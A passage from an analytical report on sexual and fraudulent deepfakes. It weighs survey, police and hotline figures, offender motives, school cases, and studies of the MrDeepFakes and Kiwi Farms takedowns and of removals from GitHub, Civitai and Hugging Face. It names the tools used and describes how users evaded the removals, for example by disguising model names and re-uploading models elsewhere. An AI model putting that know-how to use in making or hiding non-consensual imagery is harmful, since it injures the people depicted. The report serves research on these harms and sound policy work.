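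The oldest survey has the highest figures because it asked the broadest question, so the table doesn't show a trend. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between the two later surveys in the countries they share. In the United States, 2.6% of adults admitted to this behaviour in both surveys, while in Australia the share rose from 2.4% to 3.5%. One would have expected a much bigger increase, because the newer survey also counted still images and nudify apps had multiplied in the meantime.

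The surveys don't confirm that the number of adult offenders has risen sharply. They used different panels, which could hide a real rise. The same people may also be making many more images than before, or most of the growth may be among children, whom neither survey covered.

Careless answers are a serious problem when the behaviour is this rare. If 2% of respondents tick boxes at random, and half of those ticks happen to be "yes", they add a percentage point to the result. The British figure in the newest survey, 6.1%, looks especially high. *Behind the Deepfake: 8% Create; 90% Concerned*, another British survey listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gives a figure of 8% for making deepfakes of any kind, including harmless ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because someone can share an abusive image without having made it, but together they imply that an implausibly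 large share of British deepfake-making is abusive.

The survey that Hedrih reports offers one clue to how common this misuse would be without AI. Besides the 3.2% who had used AI, 1.4% had done the same things with images altered by other means. AI users outnumber the others by more than two to one, but nobody asked them whether they would otherwise have used an image editor, so the gap is not an estimate of how much misuse AI has added.

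### Partners, jokes and men as targets

In the newest survey, perpetrators most often targeted a current or former sexual partner. Those who made images mostly said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and those who shared them mostly said they did it for fun. Some wanted to destroy the person's reputation (22% of makers and 26% of sharers) or to get money (12% of makers and 20% of sharers). These percentages are approximate because they come from at most about 300 people in total.

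This differs from MrDeepFakes, where most of the targets were celebrities and most of the uploaders had never met them. Curiosity and showing off are also weak motives. Having to spend a few days training a network would probably deter people who have them, but it may not deter someone who wants revenge.

People reported sharing images of men (56%) more often than images of women (41%). In 2023, more men than women also said someone had altered a picture of them (9.4% against 6.6%). These results are odd because almost everyone in the pornography on public sites is a woman. Men may be passing round crude pictures of their friends, and blackmailers do target men. Women may also be less likely to know that an image exists if strangers made it, and some young men may not have taken the survey seriously. The published results are not enough to tell whether any of these explanations is right.

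The abuse also affects women and men differently. Among victims of all kinds of image-based sexual abuse in the 2023 survey, women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health. Men were more likely to say they were fine with it or found it funny. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) attributes the difference to sexual double standards, because of which a fabricated picture can ruin a woman's reputation in a way that has no equivalent for men. Counting incidents alone therefore makes the problem look more evenly spread between women and men than it is.

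### Interviews with offenders

Flynn and colleagues interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia in June 2024, and believe they were the first to publish such interviews. They recruited participants from a market-research company's ordinary database rather than a forum, and 33 people in it came forward as eligible. This supports the survey evidence that offenders include people with no connection to a deepfake community.

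The researchers used an old idea from criminology, "techniques of neutralization", to explain how offenders play down what they did. A person who accepts that an act is generally wrong may still deny that anyone was hurt, deny being responsible, or blame the victim. A fake image makes the first excuse unusually easy, because the offender can say it isn't really the victim's body. Lawmakers in England and Wales used much the same reasoning to leave sexual deepfakes out of the law until 2023.

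Flynn and colleagues conclude that the response has to address the availability of the tools, including through search results and advertisements, as well as criminal law. That is reasonable if easy access tempts people with weak motives, but a study of ten volunteers can't establish how common such people are. Those who agree to discuss their offence with a professor are also unlikely to be the most malicious. A British survey for the police, reported by DIGIT, points to a more hostile group, men under 45 who watch pornography and hold views commonly regarded as misogynistic. DIGIT adds that one creator had posted over 1,800 videos.

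### Teenagers

Surveys of teenagers vary even more than those of adults. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-protection charity Thorn, found that 6% of teenagers had been victims and 10% knew a victim. Only 2% of the young people surveyed had made a deepfake nude, according to Education Week (2025). Of those, 74% had targeted women and more than half had shared the image with friends or people at school. Thorn surveyed about 1,200 people, so these last two figures are based on roughly two dozen respondents.

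Thorn asked those two dozen respondents how they had found the tools, and they named app stores, search engines and social media. Young people who find a tool this way are using a finished product.

Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*, a nationally representative American survey of 1,314 people aged 13 to 17, found that 8% had made AI sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). But "AI sexual content" can show an invented character or the teenager who made it, so the 8% isn't a count of people who abused somebody. Common Sense Media separately reports that 63% of cases involved "themselves or people they know", which also combines images of the teenagers themselves with images of others. The difference between the earlier 2% and this 8% therefore doesn't show a fourfold rise in a year.

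Other estimates disagree further:

- An Australian survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 found that at least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had (Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), published by a member of parliament).
- An American survey covered by The Jerusalem Post found that 36.3% of teenagers said someone had made a sexualised AI image of them without consent.

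The American figure of 36.3% is six times Thorn's and nine times the Australian one, even though the Australian question also counted close friends. A real difference of that size between similar countries is very unlikely, so the American figure should carry little weight until another survey replicates it.

### Cases at schools

In the 2023–24 school year, 15% of American students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Exploitation*. The often-quoted figure of 40% comes from the same survey but covers deepfakes of every kind, as Langreo (2024) explains. Neither figure measures how many students were victims, since many students may hear about the same picture. According to the survey, students were the main perpetrators and the main victims.

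Indicator and WIRED have mapped the cases reported in the press. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* lists 88 cases in 28 countries. That averages about seven victims per case, but many articles didn't give the number of victims, and one North American case had more than 60 alleged victims. The WIRED analysis, reposted by WCBM, lists nearly 30 cases in North America, more than 20 in Europe, more than ten in South America and about a dozen in Australia and East Asia together.

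The map is good evidence that pupils in many countries do this with tools that need no skill, but it doesn't reliably show how often. UNICEF estimates that as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been victims, nearly 2,000 times the number on the map. That estimate is extrapolated from surveys and has the problems described above, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the map would include only about one in 20 victims.

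The map also misses most of what happened in South Korea, where police uncovered large networks on the messaging app Telegram in 2024. *My body is not your Porn* (2026) describes a Telegram room with over 220,000 participants, where a bot returned a sexual deepfake five to seven seconds after someone uploaded a woman's photograph. Each picture cost about 2,000 won (roughly $1.50). In a 2021 case, a middle-school pupil had commissioned such images from someone online, but the bot's users didn't need to find and persuade anyone to make them.

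### Child-protection figures

Kamachee and colleagues cite a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, that AI-generated abuse videos rose 26,362% between 2024 and 2025, from 13 to 3,440. The increase is real and very serious, but the percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. Good open video models had only just become available that year.

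The IWF's count of reports rose much less over a similar period, from 199 to 426, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake sextortion forces schools to remove student photos from websites*. One report can contain many videos. The IWF confirmed about 312,000 reports of abuse material of all kinds in 2025, so those involving AI were well under 1% of the total.

The CyberTipline, the US hotline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Total reports fell from about 36 million, according to *Generative AI*, to 20.5 million, so the AI-related share rose from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Vucense (2026) gives 440,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025.

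Kamachee and colleagues explain that the hotline's AI-related category covers any child exploitation involving generative AI, including guides to grooming and nudify apps. Vucense is therefore wrong to describe these as reports of AI-generated imagery. American law requires online companies to report abuse material they find, and companies file nearly all the hotline's reports. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the AI-related total for 2025 had passed one million and that Amazon had filed the vast majority, after scanning data it had collected to train its models. Amazon's reports concern existing pictures in training data, so they don't show that anyone used AI to make new ones.

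The number of reports about users trying to generate abuse material with prompts or uploaded pictures is a better measure of misuse. Medeiros and colleagues give a figure of over 30,000 for 2025, or about 3% of the AI-related total. Even this figure mostly reflects hosted services, because companies can report only what they see, and nobody files a report when someone runs an open model at home. The hotline's statistics therefore can't be used to compare open and closed tools.

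### Fraud with swapped faces and cloned voices

The Hong Kong police have reported some of the best-documented face-swap frauds. In October 2024 they announced the arrest of 27 people over a romance and investment scam that had taken about $46 million. The gang posed as attractive women online and used face swapping when a victim asked for a video call. In 2023 another gang used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts, and it used deepfakes to pass facial-recognition checks at least 20 times.

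Neither gang resembles the student or the jealous ex-partner. The romance scammers worked from an office and had recruited digital media graduates, who could easily have learned to run DeepFaceLive. An easier program saves such a group time and wages but hardly changes what it can do. Live swapping isn't always needed, either. The Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters in the Arup case had prepared their video in advance.

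Published accounts of these cases don't name the software. iProov, which sells identity checks, came closest to identifying it when it listed the open program DeepFaceLive among the three face-swap tools that attackers used most in 2023. It also reported that face-swap attacks rose by 704% from the first half of that year to the second. This lead is worth following up, but iProov profits from alarm about such attacks, and its percentage, like the IWF's figure, is hard to interpret without a starting number. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, said in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly in identity documents, but it gave no total.

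Official totals for voice-clone fraud are no more precise. In 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were cloning relatives' voices to ask for emergency payments, but victims usually can't tell whether they heard a clone or a person imitating their relative over a poor connection. The US Federal Trade Commission therefore classifies reports by the story the criminal told. In 2022 it received over 36,000 reports of people impersonating friends or family. About 5,100 of those scams took place by phone, with losses of around $11 million. Voice clones can therefore account for at most about $11 million of the family-impersonation losses reported that year, just before ElevenLabs opened to the public. Actual losses were higher because many victims never report them.

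The upper limit is low compared with a single large corporate fraud. But corporate cases can also be hard to prove. Ajder and colleagues point out that nobody released a recording of the 2019 call to the British energy firm, and that the firm's insurer was the main source for the claim that the voice was synthetic.

### Politicians

The 2019 audit singled out two political crises as landmark cases, though experts found no sign of a deepfake in either. In Gabon, opponents of the government said a video of the ailing President Bongo was fake, and soldiers who attempted a coup cited his odd appearance in it. In Malaysia, a minister dismissed a sex tape as a deepfake. Both cases show that the technology can do harm even when nobody uses it, because its existence lets people dispute genuine recordings.

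Political fakes have appeared, including a crude video in March 2022 of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, and the Biden robocall of 2024. But ordinary editing also works well. A clip of Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her sound drunk, got over 6.3 million views through one tweet by President Trump. Most deepfakes of politicians aren't attempts to deceive. *Who Are the Targets of Deepfakes?*, Öhman's study of 1,394 flagged deepfakes on YouTube and TikTok, found that they overwhelmingly showed white men and that very few made a political point, even when they featured politicians. Öhman reads them mainly as a way of making fun of powerful people.

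### The groups compared

The dates in the table are for the earliest documented uses mentioned so far, and earlier uses may exist. The skill entries are judgements based on the cases.

| Group | First documented use | Usual tool | Skill needed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | November 2017, on Reddit | Open face-swap programs, later open image models and adapters | Moderate to high | Strong: years of public posts |
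| Schoolmates and partners | Early 2018, with FakeApp; many school cases since 2023 | Nudify apps and bots | Almost none | Strong that it is widespread, weak on the rate and on the models behind the apps |
| Commercial operators | By 2019, with DeepNude and custom videos from $2.99 | Their own or adapted models | High to build a service, low to resell one | Strong on their existence, weak on which models they run |
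| Fraudsters | 2019 for a reported voice clone; 2023 for face swaps against identity checks | Voice clones and live face swaps | Low for a voice, moderate for a live swap | Good for a few police cases, poor for totals |
| Political actors | 2022 for the Zelensky video | Hosted voice cloning in the best-documented case | Low | Strong for a few incidents, with little sign of large numbers |

The second group has changed the most since 2017. It existed from the start, but in the days of FakeApp it appeared only in scattered press reports. It now appears in surveys, schools and police files in many countries, and it relies almost entirely on services that others run.

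### Why the trends look steeper than they are

Publicity can quickly change the number of recorded cases. South Korean police recorded 156 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2021, 180 in 2023 and 297 in the first seven months of 2024. The Telegram networks became a national scandal that August, and the year's total reached 1,202. The monthly average rose from about 42 before the scandal to about 180 after it. Some people may have tried the bots because of the news, but much of the increase must have come from victims who now knew to look for their pictures and from police who had started a special crackdown.

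New laws have a similar effect. Police Professional's *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes* reports that making a sexual deepfake of an adult became an offence in Britain under an act passed in June 2025. Before that, someone who made one and kept it private might not have appeared in crime records. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request, which gives victims a reason to report it. In countries where the police don't record deepfakes separately, crime records can't reveal any trend in their use. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *AIC research examines image-based sexual abuse in Australia*, for example, covers 771 alleged offenders in 2022–23 but groups deepfakes with leaked and secretly taken pictures.

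Under-reporting has the opposite effect, and its effect on the level is probably larger. In the 2023 survey, 30.9% of victims of image-based abuse had told nobody. The lawyer Carrie Goldberg, quoted by To Vima, says deepfake cases are still "underreported, under-investigated and under-prosecuted". Official counts can therefore be far too low every year and still exaggerate the rate of growth, because the share of cases reported is rising from a very low level.

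Police figures may be a little more reliable on offenders' ages than on their number. Of the 178 people whom South Korean police had charged by July 2024, before the scandal, 131 (74%) were teenagers. Of the 682 they caught in the whole year, 548 (80%) were. The rise in the teenage share may partly reflect the attention that schools received, but teenagers were already a clear majority before the publicity.

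## Studies of closing forums and sites

Reddit banned r/deepfakes on 7 February 2018, and Twitter and Discord removed similar groups around the same time. MrDeepFakes opened eight days after Reddit's ban on a privately owned website, where no larger platform could overrule the people who ran it.

### What Reddit's ban changed

Timmerman and colleagues compared monthly posts on the two forums. From January 2020 to August 2021, the forum section of MrDeepFakes averaged 724.5 posts a month and never exceeded 953. That average was about 9.5% of the number of posts on r/deepfakes in January 2018, its busiest month. In August 2018, one member wrote that the community had lost "a lot of its members" to the bans, and feared that another blow would end it.

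These figures make the ban look more effective than it probably was. Interest peaked in January 2018, when FakeApp came out and made headlines, and would presumably have fallen whatever Reddit did. The count also leaves out the video section of MrDeepFakes, so it misses the great many people who were watching deepfakes after the ban, even if far fewer were discussing them.

The ban also changed where beginners went for help. Reddit removed the technical threads along with the pornography, and both started again on the same pornography site. Timmerman and colleagues call this a cautionary tale about blanket bans. If Reddit had deleted the videos but kept the technical threads, people interested in visual effects would not have had to visit a pornography site for help. But anyone making sexual deepfakes could also have kept getting free help from those threads.

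Repeated bans made the remaining members wary. They expected any group they started on Discord to disappear, and they advised one another on encryption and throwaway accounts. When Timmerman and colleagues advertised paid interviews, the notice got more than 250 views, but only one person sat for an interview. In 2021, some members found that their internet provider was blocking the site. One of them got around the block with a VPN, which disguises where a user is connecting from, and resigned himself to paying for it every month. Blocks like this may deter casual visitors, though committed members will put up with the inconvenience.

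### The week MrDeepFakes closed

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it, and did so on 19 May. MrDeepFakes had shut down on about 5 May. In a closing notice, its operators attributed the shutdown to the permanent withdrawal of a "critical service provider".

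The notice didn't name the provider or give its reason, so nobody has confirmed a connection with the vote. Within days, the operators had another reason to stay offline, because CBC News, Bellingcat and two Danish news outlets published an investigation that identified a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure behind the site.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treat the vote and the closure as a single event because they came only a week apart. They measured what happened next on 4chan and on two other sites, which they call A and B to avoid sending visitors there. Their data cover 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, 23 of them after the vote.

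### Synthetic control

Comparing posts before and after the vote would be misleading, because a growing site would have gained posts anyway. The synthetic control method estimates what would have happened without the vote by combining data from several subforums for other kinds of pornography on the same site, which the vote should not have affected.

If Y_jt is the number of posts in comparison subforum j in week t, the estimate for the deepfake subforum is

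Ŷ_t = w_1 × Y_1t + w_2 × Y_2t + … + w_J × Y_Jt

The weights w_j can't be negative and must add up to 1. A program chooses them so that the blend follows the deepfake subforum as closely as possible before the event. The researchers then use the same weights to compute the blend for the weeks after the event. The estimated effect in each of those weeks is the real count minus the blend, Y_t − Ŷ_t.

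Suppose a deepfake subforum had 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before a closure. One comparison subforum had 80, 90 and 100, and another had 140, 150 and 160. Two-thirds of the first comparison subforum's count plus one-third of the second's equals the deepfake subforum's count in each week. If the comparison subforums have 110 and 170 posts the following week, the same weights give a prediction of 130 for the deepfake subforum. A real count of 180 would be 50 posts above the prediction.

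Blends never fit perfectly, so the researchers need to know whether a gap that size could be chance. They repeat the calculation for each comparison subforum as if the event had happened there. Each time, they divide the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. If the deepfake subforum has the largest of 50 ratios, the permutation p-value is 1/50, or 0.02. With only ten ratios to rank, the p-value can't be lower than 0.1, so a small comparison group limits how strong the evidence can be.

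### More posts on all three sites

| Site and subforum | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap | Rank of the ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
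| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

A "newly active" contributor is someone who had not posted for two months. 4chan's users are anonymous, so its contributors can't be counted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also dropped the contributor results for "Fakes" and "Celebrities", because no blend closely matched those categories before the vote.

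The increase on site A added up to about 17,000 posts over 23 weeks, or 23% of everything posted in that subforum during the study. The increases on 4chan's request board and in site B's AI category made up 15% and 5% of posts there, respectively.

The paper marks the 4chan result as significant because 0.100 is the lowest p-value possible with ten boards. That standard is generous, since a board chosen at random would come first one time in ten, and the result misses the usual 5% threshold. The "Fakes" category shows no detectable change, and the fall in "Celebrities" could easily be chance.

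### Whether the users moved

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly displaced activity to other platforms. But they didn't follow individual users across sites, so they can't show that anyone who left MrDeepFakes moved to the other three.

The increases also look too large to consist only of people who used to upload to MrDeepFakes. Site A's gap of 111 newly active contributors a week adds up to about 2,560 over the 23 weeks, but only 1,880 people had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. (Someone who stops posting for two months and comes back counts twice, so the 2,560 will include some repeats.) Site A alone also gained more than four times as many posts a week as MrDeepFakes had averaged over its life up to then, which was roughly 160, though MrDeepFakes was growing fast. Some of MrDeepFakes' millions of viewers may have started posting elsewhere, perhaps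 to share videos they had saved, which would still be displacement, but of viewers rather than the people who made the videos.

Better tools could explain the increases without any displacement. A new image or video model gives people more to post in an AI subforum but not in a subforum of amateur photographs, so the blend can't account for it. Alibaba released the first open version of its Wan video model in late February 2025, a few weeks before posts in site A's deepfake subforum began to rise above its blend. On site B, posts in the AI category dipped slightly after the closure and rose sharply only from mid-June, which is rather late for people who were looking for another site in early May.

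The two null results also count against displacement to site B. Almost all of the content on MrDeepFakes depicted celebrities, so its former members' videos would have belonged under "Fakes" and "Celebrities". Neither category grew detectably, and the category that did grow also covers AI pictures of people who don't exist. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that uploaders may have started avoiding the two riskier labels, which would hide a real increase.

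The main problem with site A is that its deepfake subforum broke from the trend in mid-March and the gap was obvious by mid-April, before the vote and well before the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore reran the analysis as if the event had happened on 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, at 762.7 posts a week, but the ratio of later to earlier error rose from 79.1 to 634.9.

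They take this as a sign that the increase is robust, and it is, but the much higher ratio also means that the break fits mid-March better than late April. A site's closure in May can't have caused an increase that began in March. They suggest that users may have anticipated the new laws, and some may have, but it seems unlikely that many ordinary users of a pornography forum were following a bill through Congress.

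4chan had a different problem, because an incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April and it reopened only three days before the vote. The method assumes that nothing else disrupts the comparison boards, but the outage disrupted all of them. People who wanted a picture made may have come back sooner than people who were only browsing. However, a backlog of requests should have cleared within a few weeks, so the outage is a poor explanation for a gap that lasted months.

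Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan's request board and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, such as girlfriends, wives, co-workers and classmates. MrDeepFakes officially refused to provide deepfakes of such people. Some of these requests might once have gone to MrDeepFakes in private messages, but the growth on 4chan looks more like new demand than the celebrity forum's users moving there.

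The law may also have affected the comparison subforums. Several on site A share material from OnlyFans and other paid platforms, and the Act also makes it a crime to publish genuine intimate pictures without consent. If the law made people there more careful, the blend would be too low and the gap too large.

### Whether the total would have been higher

Even if some users did move to other sites, the closure could still have reduced the total number of posts, provided it added fewer posts elsewhere than MrDeepFakes would have carried had it stayed open. For example, if MrDeepFakes would have had 400 posts a week and 150 of them moved, posts on the other sites would increase, but there would be 250 fewer posts a week overall.

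Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not estimate how much activity the closure of MrDeepFakes removed or how much it added elsewhere. The gaps they measured combine that added activity with the effect of everything else that favoured deepfake subforums that spring, including new tools. If the tools explain the whole gap, the closure removed all of MrDeepFakes' activity without adding any elsewhere. If the publicity attracted many newcomers, the closure could have added more activity than it removed.

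It is more likely that total activity grew in 2025 and would have grown somewhat more if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. The closure could have increased the total only if each lost post led to more than one new post elsewhere, and nothing in the data suggests such a strong reaction. This is a judgement, because nobody has counted activity across all the sites, chat groups and apps where it could have gone.

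Posts are also only part of the harm. The closure took down a free, searchable video library with over a billion views and the most complete collection of guides for beginners. Copies of both survive, but they are probably harder to find. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted contributions, not views, so their study provides little evidence about the effect of losing the library and guides.

The study is better evidence about deterrence. If the vote had frightened people away from sexual deepfakes in general, activity on the three sites should have fallen below the estimates, unless new tools hid the effect. No site had a statistically detectable fall. But the study tested the announcement of a law more than its enforcement. Platforms had no duty to remove anything until May 2026, nearly eight months after the data end, and the researchers saw no evidence of removals on any of the sites.

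### What happened to Kiwi Farms

The best comparison is Kiwi Farms, a long-running harassment forum that had nothing to do with deepfakes. Its members track and torment individuals, several of whom have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member made a false report of murder that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist. She started a campaign to shut down the forum, and within two weeks Cloudflare, which shields websites from floods of hostile traffic, had dropped it. Other suppliers followed, including some companies that run the internet's main cables. The forum was completely offline for a week in September and another in October.

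Vu, Hutchings and Anderson had collected about ten million of the forum's posts over several years. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that daily posts and traffic had fallen by about half once the forum was stably back online, and were still at that level at the end of 2022.

Kiwi Farms' users moved only briefly. Activity on the forum's Telegram channels rose quickly whenever the site was down, sometimes above the forum's earlier level, and faded once the site came back. The main rival forum saw no significant change. Displacement that looks large in the first month can therefore disappear by the fourth. The 23 weeks of data on sites A and B are enough to rule out displacement that brief, but MrDeepFakes, unlike Kiwi Farms, never reopened to draw its users back.

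Vu and colleagues report that about 87% of casual users left while half the core members stayed. This fits the idea that friction mostly discourages less committed people, but the 87% overstates the takedown's effect. It counts everyone who had posted occasionally since 2013 and didn't post in the four months after Cloudflare's decision, and many of those 52,430 people must have drifted away years earlier. The figure for core members has the same problem, so more than half of those still active in 2022 probably stayed. The fall in daily users, which Vu and colleagues put at about 30% in one place and half in another, is a better guide to the effect.

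The attempt also brought in new people. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold when Cloudflare dropped it, and nearly 1,500 newcomers joined over the following months. For their first two weeks, their posts were more than twice as toxic as usual, according to an automated scoring tool. Vu and colleagues had no data on offline harassment, so they couldn't tell whether the victims were safer.

They attribute Kiwi Farms' survival largely to its owner, who found new suppliers, built his own protection against attacks and eventually hosted the site through his own company. They argue that taking away a forum's suppliers one by one is unlikely to work unless someone also arrests or otherwise stops the person who keeps restoring it. MrDeepFakes fits this argument. It never came back after losing one supplier, whereas Kiwi Farms survived losing many. The exposure of MrDeepFakes' alleged operator may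 explain the difference, but a single case can't establish that.

The Kiwi Farms study also suggests a direct test for displacement. Vu and colleagues looked for returning members among 1,571 new accounts by searching for usernames that were very similar to an old one and too unusual for the match to be a coincidence, and found 83. Researchers could compare the public usernames from MrDeepFakes with those on sites A and B in the same way. This method would miss anyone who chose a completely new name, so the count would be a minimum.

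### The Take It Down Act in force

The Act's removal duties took effect on 19 May 2026. Platforms must give people a way to request the removal of an intimate image, and must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). A slightly altered copy, or a new fake made from the same photograph, could therefore require another request.

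The FTC wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline, including Meta, Reddit and X. The day after the deadline, it warned 12 nudify services that appeared to have no process for requesting removal. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, but in its template for the warning letter the FTC calls these potential violations and says the letter isn't a formal determination. In September the agency was asking victims to report platforms that miss the time limit, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It doesn't appear to have fined or sued any company under the Act so far.

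The removal duty is also poorly suited to nudify services. These services send the picture to the customer, who may post it elsewhere or show it to friends on a phone. A service could add a removal request form to comply with this part of the law and still keep making the pictures.

The removal duty is likely to work unevenly, as the three sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied illustrate. Site B seems to cooperate with removal requests, and lists over 700 models, publishers and sites whose material it says it won't host. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts vanish within days anyway, often before anyone could act on one. Site A offers no way to request removal, ignores copyright complaints, and uses companies in Belize and a changing set of suppliers. So the duty helps most on large platforms that want to stay within the law. That still helps a lot when a victim's picture is circulating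 on Instagram or Snapchat, where her friends would see it.

Prosecutors have gone further than the FTC. According to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026), the Act allows up to two years in prison for publishing such images and lets the government seize property used in the crime. In June 2026, federal agents used this power to seize the web addresses of two galleries. The galleries had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian and French authorities took part, and Hoodline's *Newark Feds Snatch Deepfake Porn Domains in Overseas Bust* (2026) reports an arrest in Nice.

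Two more operations followed in the autumn. In September the Manhattan district attorney seized the web addresses of 12 sites with deepfakes of more than 1,200 people, but wouldn't say whether arrests would follow (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). In October the FBI and the French authorities seized two sites that also carried child abuse material, and arrested a 25-year-old suspected of running them (Johnson, 2026, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*).

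Seizing a web address doesn't delete the site's files. An operator with a backup can reopen at another address, and Kiwi Farms' visitors moved between half a dozen addresses in a few weeks. If Vu and colleagues are right about operators, the seizures that came with an arrest should last longer than the Manhattan seizure.

No published study has tested this, but the operations make a better test possible. They targeted different sites on three dates over five months, whereas in 2025 the vote, the closure and the new tools all came in the same spring. If activity elsewhere rose after each seizure but not in the weeks between, new tools would be an unlikely explanation for the rise.

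## Removing code, models and apps

Seizing a gallery's web address doesn't affect the programs and models that people used to make its content. Code hosts, model repositories and app stores have removed some of these. Each service has different kinds of users, and a removal may stop a teenager even if it barely inconveniences a programmer.

### DeepNude and GitHub

When DeepNude's makers withdrew the app in June 2019, customers already had working copies, and some reverse-engineered it. The makers then published the core code themselves, saying there was no longer any point in hiding it. In July, GitHub took down that project and other copies under its rule against sexually obscene content.

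By then anyone who wanted to build a service could already have the code. A year later Sensity (formerly Deeptrace, which ran the 2019 audit) reported that a Telegram bot was running on an open version of DeepNude. The bot's users had shared fake nudes of about 100,000 women. Copies of DeepNude were also soon back on GitHub. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, found DeepNude projects there alongside DeepFaceLab.

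In 2024 GitHub banned projects that are designed for making sexual deepfakes or that encourage people to make them, but it allows other software that people could use that way. The rule protects film-makers and people who build detectors, but it also means that the wording of a project's page can decide whether the code stays up. DeepFaceLab's links to MrDeepFakes would count against it, whereas Deep-Live-Cam's page asks users to get consent. In January 2025 WIRED found more than a dozen programs used for sexual deepfakes still on GitHub.

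Removing a project could still discourage beginners. Taking down the DeepFaceLab and DeepFaceLive project pages would have broken a link in more than half of the YouTube tutorials that Timmerman and colleagues examined, until someone updated the links. Nobody outside GitHub knows how many people give up when they reach a dead link.

### Civitai's ban on real people

Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. The Take It Down Act became law that same month, so the timing doesn't show which motive mattered more. Pressure from payment processors was probably the stronger motive, because they can cut off a site's income regardless of the law, while the Act deals with publishing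 images and doesn't mention adapters.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* cites a count by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models under the ban. This fits the earlier count by Hawkins and colleagues, which would have reached about 46,000 by May 2025 if uploads had continued at the same pace.

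Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period before deleting their models, and users made copies during it. They had begun organising on the chat service Discord earlier that month, when the payment firms' pressure became public, and they shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. By July they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 models, about a tenth of the number deleted.

The 10% figure could understate how much survived. Hundreds of people were still adding models when 404 Media counted, and they had good reason to save the popular ones first. If a small share of the models had accounted for most of the downloads, saving the most popular 10% would satisfy most of the demand. The ban also couldn't remove files that people had already downloaded.

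However, the surviving copies were much harder to find. Uploaders disguised them with names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name turned up nothing. People had to know about a separate archive website, look up the old Civitai model there and follow a link. Someone already in the Discord group could do this in a minute, but someone who had only heard that such models existed probably couldn't.

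Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. Its content policy banned sexual content made without consent but had no explicit rule against models of real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, and that others remained online after the eventual removals.

Civitai also kept much of what people need to make sexual deepfakes. The ban covered only likenesses, so base models tuned for pornography stayed, and anyone who had saved a likeness adapter could still use it with them. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for coded terms associated with abusive models and found more than 29,000 models. They point out that a coded term in a model's name doesn't prove what the model is for.

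The ban's effect may grow with time. Each adapter is tied to a particular base model, so the saved collection will become less useful as people move to newer base models. People will then have to remake each likeness, without a large public site for sharing it. A count of adapters made for base models released after May 2025 would show how far the supply has fallen, but no one has published one.

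### The rise on 4chan

Medeiros and colleagues found that 4chan users mentioned tools, adapters and file-sharing services more often in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's announcement. They suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai.

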